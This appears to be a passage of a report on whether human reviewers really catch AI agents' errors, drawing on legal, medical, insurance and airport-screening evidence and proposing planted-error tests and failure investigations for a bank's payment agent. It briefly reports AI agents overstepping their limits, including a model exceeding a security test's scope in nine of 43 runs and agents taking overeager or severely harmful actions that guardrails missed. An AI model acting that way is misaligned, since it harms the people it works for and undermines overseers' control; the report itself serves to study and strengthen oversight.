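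Rare errors are hardest to reproduce in an experiment, because researchers need enough errors to count. Suppose analysts see 2,000 payment requests a day, four of which are wrong, and do as well as the volunteers with the best screen. They would stop three of the four but also refuse about 283 legitimate payments. If they learned that nearly all their refusals were mistaken, they would probably approve more requests and miss more of the wrong ones. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this, but none of these experiments gave people the same requests with different shares of errors, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from the rarity of errors and how much from fatigue.

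## What the record of professional review shows

Most people in those experiments had little to lose if they approved a harmful action. Lawyers and doctors have years of training and can lose money or their licence if they make a mistake. Studies of their work suggest that expertise helps people reject wrong AI output, but that experts still accept some of it. The effect of personal liability is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many errors these professionals catch before anyone else sees them.

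### Lawyers who sign what they haven't checked

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US court typically certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law. The signature works like an approval gate, with a named person responsible for the result. Lawyers have still filed many documents containing fake cases or quotations generated by a language model.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, which would mean that lawyers have fewer errors to catch rather than that their checking has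 improved.

In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database. Of these, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by the time of the count.

None of these figures is an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid case citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they suggest is that people are bad at citation too. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases,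 all things considered.

A Delaware case shows how review can fail even when it is clear who is responsible. In January 2026, a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented citations and quotations. The lawyer filed a correction the next day. The judge, Will (2026), found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the correction had only removed the quotation marks and had kept the false statements of law. For example, it still cited one decision for a principle about the financial interests of company managers, although that decision was about someone's private use of company money.

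The lawyer had blamed a paralegal's check. Will held that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, let alone an AI program.

The firm had many of the controls that a bank might show an examiner. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, and didn't recheck them. Despite these controls, the false statements reached the court. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards.

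Adding names to a document doesn't guarantee that more people check it. In a Delaware federal case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. One of them said he had received it at the last minute. The output of specialised software also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before answering.

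People's later accounts of their review can also be unreliable. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the fabricated quotations in it came from an AI tool. This is another reason for a bank to record what an analyst opens and checks during the review.

These cases prove that liability doesn't prevent all errors, but not that it has no effect. Some older experimental evidence suggests that it helps. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A fine imposed years later for one brief in thousands is a much weaker incentive than having to justify one's answers at the end of an experiment.

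Courts have a second safeguard in the opposing lawyers, who have a strong reason to read every citation and who found the errors in the Delaware case. No opponent reads the approvals of the payment-alert agent, so if an analyst wrongly releases the £48,000, the bank may not find out until the customer reports a fraud.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can test doctors more precisely, because they can write cases with known diagnoses. A randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors, in three of the six cases according to the trial's registration,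 *Trust or Verify?*. The abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes use of the model as voluntary. About 70% of participants consulted it.

According to the newsletter writer Patel, doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Doctors given the flawed suggestions were also less accurate in naming the most likely diagnosis, by 18.3 percentage points. The two averages differ by 11.6 points, but Patel gives the difference in the main score as 14, presumably after statistical adjustment.

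The average includes three cases in which both groups got correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 23 points. Patel attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the effect of wrong advice. It can't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

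| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who looked only at average performance could easily miss the value of experience. The most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong, but even they got more than half of those cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated and an unusually large share were wrong, so the percentages don't apply directly to hospitals.

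*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently, and that explanations of the output don't consistently help. It also describes a simulated test in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who hadn't. Software couldn't reliably distinguish the two sets, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

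### When people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39.

Combinations of people and AI usually beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people who know a task well can also tell when to overrule the AI. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Approving a payment is a decision, and an analyst who is worse than the agent at spotting fraud might reject more right recommendations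 than wrong ones.

A 2024 trial fits this pattern. Fifty doctors, half of them with access to a language model, diagnosed up to six cases in an hour. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

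Later research suggests that the result depends on how the work is divided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which the benefits were stronger when doctors had AI training or the process was designed for collaboration.

Breast screening is the best example of a successful division of work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, reported by Hernström and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, helped by the software's marks on suspicious areas.

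| | Standard double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The radiologists who used AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the readers may have missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, so AI-supported reading was at least not meaningfully worse.

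Unlike the doctors in the trial with flawed advice, these radiologists had a narrow question, specialised software and the original image in front of them. The software also directed their attention to the riskiest cases. A bank that assigns analysts by risk in the same way would need to know that its risk scores are as informative as the software's. The radiology trial can't show that analysts reading a language model's recommendation would do as well.

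### Officials and insurers who approve automated results

Some reviewers can overrule software but almost never do. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to research published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The reasons included a lack of time, fear of questions from superiors and a belief that the program was objective. The government later scrapped the system.

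Review times are better evidence of neglect than a low rate of refusals, which doesn't prove neglect here any more than it does with the approval prompts in Claude Code. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests the insurer considered acceptable for it, and the doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, or about 100 hours in total.

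Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody was refused care. The software matched codes and was much simpler than a language model. But 1.2 seconds isn't enough time to open a patient's file, so the doctors' signatures could not have added a medical judgement about individual patients.

Adding a second such doctor wouldn't help either, because the two together would spend only 2.4 seconds on a case. A bank that requires two analysts for the largest payments should check their review times before it treats the second signature as evidence that a payment was properly reviewed.

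### Whether oversight rules protect people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting the algorithm's mistakes. Green also argued that the policies give governments a reason to use flawed systems, because a human reviewer seems to make them safe. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of on those who bought or built the system.

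The medical trials support the first part of this argument, although they show that reviewers' performance varies a lot with their experience and how the work is designed. The second part depends on what would happen without the reviewer. Some organisations would give up a system they couldn't legally use without a reviewer, while others would run it unsupervised if the law allowed.

People also do more than catch errors. Suppose the lending agent refuses an applicant because of two missed payments, and she explains that she was in hospital at the time. Her explanation isn't in the file, so even a perfect check of the agent's work wouldn't reveal it. A loan officer can listen to her, decide that the policy should allow for her hospital stay and change the result. The applicant also knows whom to ask and who is responsible for the answer.

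This is a good reason to keep people involved, but only if they have time and authority, which the Polish clerks often lacked. Appeals also help only the people who make them, and according to the ProPublica report, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal refusals from its system.

Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to public review. The EU's AI Act requires less. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, although the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and office culture contribute to it. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan did worse with wrong advice even after a 20-hour course on AI.

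### How developers supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large field study, suggests that people approve fewer individual agent actions as they gain experience. It covers use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before the company introduced auto mode. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

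Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical interpretation, noting that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Interruptions need cautious interpretation because many had nothing to do with catching a mistake. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user provided missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

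Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. People who dislike working with agents probably stop long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. The two averages also don't show that the people who switched off approvals were the ones who interrupted more.

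A change in the number of interventions is ambiguous, because users may intervene more often when they pay closer attention or when the agent gets worse, and less often for the opposite reasons. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as progress too.

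*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four kinds of oversight from interviews with 17 developers. Developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A count of approvals would miss most of this oversight, including the work that prevents errors.

The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants fixed only 39% of the defects that passed the automatic tests. Mitchell and colleagues mention another shortcut from these interviews, assuming that the agent would do exactly what its plan said. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

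Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all of them used agents at least weekly. The study can therefore identify habits but not show how common they are.

Together, the two studies indicate a shift towards monitoring in software development, along with some neglect. It would be risky to assume the same at a bank, because an analyst can't test a payment before releasing it, whereas developers can run code and undo most changes. Anthropic itself says that the shift may be slower, or take a different form, where checking the agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

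Reviewers may also lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they need to take over. An analyst who has only approved recommendations for two years may no longer know how to investigate an alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks and deliberately preserving their skills, but their paper includes no test of whether this works.

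### Errors that nobody counts

Records of professional review contain only the errors that someone noticed. Suppose the bank's analysts refuse 30 wrong payments in a year, and customers later report another ten that the analysts had approved. The catch rate appears to be 75%. If the analysts also approved 60 more that nobody discovered, the actual rate was 30%, but the bank's records would be the same.

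The errors that come to light aren't a random sample either. A customer who loses £48,000 will complain, but one who is laundering money won't report that the bank let a payment through. An applicant whom the lending agent wrongly refused may go to another lender and never learn of the mistake.

This makes automation bias hard to prove after the fact. Laux and Ruschemeier note that showing a reviewer relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which is difficult or impossible for many decisions. Breast screening partly solves the problem by following up everyone, including women whose mammograms looked normal. A bank could also follow up a random sample of released payments for several months, although it would still miss fraud that neither the customer nor the bank recognised.

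## Testing whether your own reviewers catch errors

A bank can test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch, since it can't count the real errors that nobody noticed. For agents, Reid and colleagues recommend mixing invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the requests sent to reviewers for approval.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners the same way. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator's new baggage scanners would show screeners fake images of guns and other threats and record their responses. Many airports now use this method, called threat image projection.

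### How to run the test

Suppose the bank sends 592 payment alerts a day to nine analysts, as in one of the earlier staffing estimates. It could run the test in six steps:

1. Write the cases. They should cover different kinds of error and different levels of harm. An experienced analyst with plenty of time confirms the right answer to each.
2. Run the cases through the guardrails in a test copy of the system, and keep only those that get past them. Reviewers never see the others in real work.
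3. Add the cases to the live queue at random times, spread across analysts and shifts.
4. Tell analysts that tests take place, but not when or which cases. Someone outside the team keeps the list.
5. Record when the analyst opened the request, which evidence they looked at, their verdict, their reason and the time they took.
6. Tell analysts the results after the test, and remove the planted cases from the bank's ordinary statistics.

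For the payment-alert agent, the cases might include these:

| Planted error | What the analyst has to notice | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the sanctions list only for a trading name | The payment goes to a company with a different legal name | Very high |
| Account number doesn't match the invoice | Two long numbers differ | High |
| Agent used another customer's profile | The customer numbers differ | High |
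| Agent describes a payment as below the review limit when it is above it | The two amounts contradict the statement | Medium |
| Risk score is a day old | The date is wrong | Low |

The reason for a refusal matters because an analyst can refuse a planted payment without noticing the error. An analyst who refuses the first case because the amount looks high has missed the incomplete sanctions check and would probably approve the same error on a smaller payment. The bank should report such refusals separately.

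Planting cases at a higher rate gives faster results but makes errors more common, and so easier to spot, than they are in reality. In the earlier example, four requests in 2,000 were wrong, or 0.2%. At that rate the bank would plant about one case a day and need more than two months to reach 50. At 0.5%, it would plant about three a day and reach 50 in 17 working days.

### Keeping planted payments from going out

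An analyst's approval of a planted request must not move any money. In its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

A bank's approval gate starts real payments, so the test needs more than one safeguard to stop planted requests from being paid. The bank can use invented customers and accounts that don't exist in the live payment system. It can also have the gate sign approvals of planted requests with a test key that the payment system rejects. Before the test, an engineer should approve every planted case in a copy of the system and confirm that none triggers a payment, email or report to the authorities.

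Airports add the threat to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener responds, the software reveals the test and the screener has to inspect the image again without the planted item. If the bank adds an error to a real alert, it likewise has to put the original alert back in the queue, which makes the customer wait longer. Using invented customers avoids this delay, but analysts may recognise them if, for example, they all opened their accounts in the same week.

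### What airports learned from planted threats

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Software added these images to the scans of 2.9% of bags. The paper compares the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

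Screeners who found more planted images also found more of the real items in covert tests. The odds of passing a covert test were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-image score. This is good evidence that planted tests measure real detection ability. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. A bank's planted-error score probably also overstates how many real errors its reviewers catch.

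The airport's experience shows several side effects:

- Familiarity: scores rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't establish whether screeners had improved or had come to know the images.
- Artificial appearance: some planted items look wrong, for example because they lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimate that without them, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%.
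- False reassurance: when the software reports that a suspicious bag contains no planted image, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

The bank can reduce these effects by retiring cases after a few uses and building new ones from recent near misses. It should also withhold the result until the end of the test. If analysts learn at once that a suspicious request wasn't a test, they may relax when they should investigate.

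Immediate feedback could also distort the measurement. An analyst who has just learned of a missed error may be unusually careful with the next request, as people seemed to be after a visible failure in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### How precise the catch rate is

Suppose the analysts catch 40 of the 50 planted errors, so the catch rate is 80%. A suitable 95% confidence interval for n planted errors and a catch rate p is

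(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. This formula, known as the Wilson interval, also works when reviewers catch everything.

| Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

If the analysts catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true miss rate could be anywhere from one in nine to one in three. If the 50 include ten errors of each of five kinds, the result for any one kind is as imprecise as the first row. The bank should therefore plant more of the errors that could do the most harm.

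The interval accounts only for chance variation. It doesn't account for the possibility that planted errors might be easier to catch than real ones, and it is too narrow if one analyst reviewed most of the cases.

The test is also a weak measure of individual analysts' performance, because each would see only five or six of the 50 cases. Buser and colleagues measured how well planted images distinguish better screeners from worse ones. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about a person, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that took 214 images on average. At three planted cases a day among nine analysts, the bank would need about two and a half years to show each analyst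 that many.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their test scores. If a bank did this with its analysts after 50 test cases, it would mostly be rewarding luck. It would also give analysts a reason to look for signs of a test instead of signs of fraud.

### Why approvals and false refusals both matter

An analyst who refuses every request catches every planted error, so the bank also has to count refusals of sound requests. Because refusals are few, a second analyst can check all of them.

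The approval rate can't replace these two measures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong requests refused | Sound requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Good | 80 | 20 | 99% |
| Refuses one request in 100 at random | 1 | 99 | 99% |

All three reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches everything and another almost nothing.

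With both rates, the bank can also find out whether analysts can't recognise errors or are just reluctant to refuse. Suppose one team catches 80% of the planted errors and refuses 10% of sound requests, while another catches 60% and refuses 2%. Psychologists measure the ability to tell the two apart as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the catch rate, F the false refusal rate, and z converts each into a position on the normal curve. The first team scores 2.12 and the second 2.31. The second team is slightly better at recognising errors, but refuses less readily. It might catch more if managers made clear that a mistaken refusal is acceptable, while the first team needs better evidence or training. Buser and colleagues couldn't make this calculation for the airport because its system didn't record false alarms separately from other rejected bags.

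### A second look at real cases

Planted tests reveal only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. To find others, the bank can have a second analyst review a random sample of real requests without seeing the first analyst's verdict or the agent's recommendation. Reid and colleagues suggest giving this reviewer ample time and comparing the results with those of reviewers with a normal workload. A third person should settle disagreements, because the second analyst can be wrong too.

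The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives 10% as an example sampling rate in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). For the bank, that would be 59 requests a day. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly ten hours, the work of about two analysts.

The sample should include alerts that never reached the gate. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) similarly proposes mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't simply trust its selection. It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output.

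Two independent reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many errors both analysts missed. Suppose that in 600 requests the first analyst found 12 errors, the second found 15, and nine errors were found by both. The first analyst therefore caught nine of the 15 errors that the second found, or 60%. If that rate applies to all errors, there were about 20 in total (12 / 0.6). Together the analysts found 18, so they both missed about two.

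This estimate is too low if both analysts find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. If neither knows that sanctions lists use legal names, both will approve every payment that was screened under another name, and their agreement will look like evidence that the screening was correct.

### Combining a guardrail with a reviewer

The same problem arises when a reviewer checks what a guardrail has let through. Suppose an agent attempts 20 harmful actions, the guardrail misses 17% and the reviewer catches 13.6%. This example is only illustrative because the rates come from different tests, with the 17% based on Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions and the 13.6% on its paid testers.

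The guardrail lets through an average of 3.4 actions (20 × 0.17). If the reviewer's errors are independent of the guardrail's, the reviewer stops 13.6% of these, or about 0.5. If their errors coincide, the reviewer stops fewer:

| Relation between the errors | Stopped by the reviewer | Harmful actions left | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.46 | 2.94 | 85.3% |
| Partly coincide, as in Anthropic's experiment | 0.18 | 3.22 | 83.9% |
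| Coincide completely | 0 | 3.40 | 83.0% |

The middle row uses the result that the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed, or about 5%.

The combined catch rate would be 96.6%, the sum of the two rates, only if the guardrail had missed every action the reviewer caught.

A better reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A reviewer who catches 80% of all harmful actions would leave about 0.7 of the 20 if their errors were independent of the guardrail's, but 3.4 if they missed everything the guardrail missed. The planted cases should therefore be errors that get past the guardrail, since the reviewer's catch rate on those determines how many harmful actions remain. The reviewer also needs evidence that the guardrail doesn't have, such as a phone call to the customer.

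### What to change when the catch rate is poor

The test records can help the bank choose a remedy. If analysts never opened the evidence that contained the error, the approval screen may be at fault. If they catch fewer errors late in a shift, they may need breaks. If almost everyone misses a kind of error that software could check for, a fixed rule is better than more training.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
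|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Tested once with a simulated assistant: people with fewer requests weren't stricter |
| Better evidence on the screen | Tested: people refused more forbidden requests in one experiment, but a redesigned interface in another didn't help them find more errors |
| Feedback on missed errors | Partly tested: programmers fixed more hidden defects after seeing their results, but practice may explain the rise |
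| Breaks and rotation | Evidence from other work: breaks improve attention, but the agent experiments didn't test them |
| Second reviewer | Not tested in the agent experiments |
| Fixed rule instead of a reviewer | Tested on agents: rules cut policy violations sharply, but only where someone had written a correct rule |

Some of the evidence for giving reviewers breaks comes from planted images. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to find fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. The decline started at 2% and accelerated. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed positions about every 20 minutes. Payment alerts take longer to review than X-ray images, so the bank would have to find its own interval between breaks.

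The bank may also need to reduce the number of requests if its analysts lack time to review them properly. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the bank can slow the agent, pause less important work or add reviewers.

After a change, the bank should test again with new cases. Suppose the analysts now catch 47 of 50 errors, up from 40. If the change had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The bank should therefore plant more errors before it tells an examiner that the remedy worked.

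### What a regulator could accept as proof

None of the rules described earlier sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could still reasonably ask how the bank knows that its oversight works, and a policy, a training certificate or a log full of approvals wouldn't show that it does. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a hiring manager who rubber-stamps the rejection of candidates whom software has rated "red". The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

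The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, calls for a documented test plan with a sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. It also calls for a log of the reasons whenever a reviewer overrides the AI, and lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional test. The EDPS checklist includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, but only where the test harms neither the reviewers' performance nor the people affected. The EDPS says the checklist isn't a formal compliance tool, so completing it wouldn't prove that a bank had met its legal duties.

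A convincing file for the payment-alert agent would contain:

- the test plan, with the target and the date on which the bank set it
- the planted cases and the reasons for choosing them
- catch rates for each kind of error, with intervals, and the false refusal rate
- results of the blind second reviews
- review times and workloads during the test, compared with those on ordinary days
- every failed target, what the bank changed and the result of the next test.

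Someone outside the payments team should run the test, because managers who need a good result could choose easy cases. An examiner could also supply a few cases, which the bank would add to the queue without seeing them first.

A good catch rate wouldn't be enough for the lending agent, because how the law on automated decisions applies also depends on whether the loan officer really considers the applicant and can change the result. The bank could use as evidence real cases in which officers overrode the agent because of something an applicant told them.

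Good reviewers also can't make up for a bad agent. If the agent makes 50 errors a day and the analysts catch 80% of them, ten still get through. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design problem and shouldn't be used until it's fixed.

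## Investigating a failure and answering an examiner

Suppose the payment-alert agent had recommended "dismiss" instead of "investigate" for the £48,000 payment, an analyst had approved the dismissal, and the bank had released the money. Three weeks later, the customer reports that a fraudster sent the invoice. An examiner now wants to know what went wrong, whether it could happen again and who is responsible.

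The bank should first try to recall the payment and hold any others to the same beneficiary. It can then preserve the records, build a timeline, rerun the case, search for other affected cases and write its account, in that order.

### Preserving the records

Some of the evidence may disappear within days, because engineers often keep their copies of traces for only a few weeks. On the first day, the bank should:

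- suspend automatic deletion in every system that holds a copy of the trace
- ask the model provider and other suppliers to keep their records
- save the prompts, tool definitions, code and policy rules the agent used, along with the sanctions list from that day
- save the approval screen as the analyst saw it
- find out when the provider will retire the model, because the reruns have to finish before then.

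Someone outside the payments team should make the copies, check their hashes and record who handles them.

A quick repair can destroy evidence. If an engineer rewrites the system prompt before anyone has saved the old one, the bank can no longer rerun the case under the original conditions. It's safer to stop the agent from releasing payments and leave everything else unchanged.

### Building the timeline

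The investigators combine the agent's trace with records from other systems:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:15 | Agent searches the sanctions list of 3 December for "Norvale Trading" and finds no match | Agent's trace, sanctions service's log |
| 10:02:31 | Software reads the label "dismiss" in the model's response | Agent's trace |
| 10:19:04 | Analyst 117 opens the request | Approval system |
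| 10:19:40 | Analyst 117 approves the dismissal without opening the sanctions result | Approval system |
| 10:19:41 | Bank sends £48,000 | Payment system |
| 21 days later | Customer reports the fraud | Recording of the call |
| 22 days later | Investigators find the company's legal name on the list of 3 December | Saved copy of the list |

Ren and colleagues recommend that every stage that involves an agent should have at least one source of evidence the agent doesn't control. In this case, only the label has no evidence other than the agent's trace.

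The systems' clocks may show different times. If the payment system's clock is three seconds slow, its log can give a release an earlier timestamp than the approval that came before it. The investigators should measure the difference between the clocks before they conclude that the agent bypassed the gate.

A language model can help investigators find relevant entries, but it shouldn't decide where the failure began. Ren and colleagues cite Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

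### Rerunning the case

The bank decides in advance to run the case 20 times and report every result, so that it can't keep rerunning it until the results look good. It reuses the original conditions and saved tool results, and checks any new name against the sanctions list from the original date.

In 17 of the 20 reruns, the agent searches for both "Norvale Trading" and the company's legal name, finds the match and correctly escalates the alert. In the other three, it searches only for "Norvale Trading" and recommends "dismiss".

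The agent got the right answer in 17 of 20 reruns (85%), so it could usually solve the case with the tools and data it had. The three failures show that it can still make the same mistake. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval for its error rate is wide, from 5% to 36%. The original run is left out of the count because the bank chose this case after the agent had got it wrong.

The result doesn't show that the original error was bad luck. The provider may have changed its servers since then, which could have made the error more or less likely than it was on the day. The result also doesn't show why the agent left out the legal name that time, or how often it makes mistakes on other alerts. Even 20 right answers out of 20 wouldn't be a reason to doubt the trace, since an agent that sometimes fails can still get 20 right in a row.

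The bank would learn very little from a single rerun. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a security test in nine of 43 runs. Someone who checked one of the 43 runs at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

If the provider has retired the model, the bank can only rerun the case on a successor, which provides little evidence about the original error. Anthropic recreated the situations behind some earlier security incidents and tested newer models on them. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33%, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. The drop measures the newer models' improvement.

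The bank can also use reruns to test a repair. Suppose it tells the agent in the prompt to search for legal names, and the agent then escalates the alert in all 20 reruns. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as large as that between 17 and 20 would occur about 23% of the time even if the new instruction made no difference. The precondition on legal names described earlier would be a more reliable repair.

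The bank can also repeat the human decision by disguising the case with invented names and giving it to ten other analysts in their normal queue, with the original approval screen and workload. They must not know about the fraud, because the mistake looks obvious to anyone who does. If nine of the ten approve the dismissal, the 95% interval for the approval rate is wide, at 60% to 98%, but it suggests that most analysts would have made the same decision as analyst 117.

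### Searching for other affected cases

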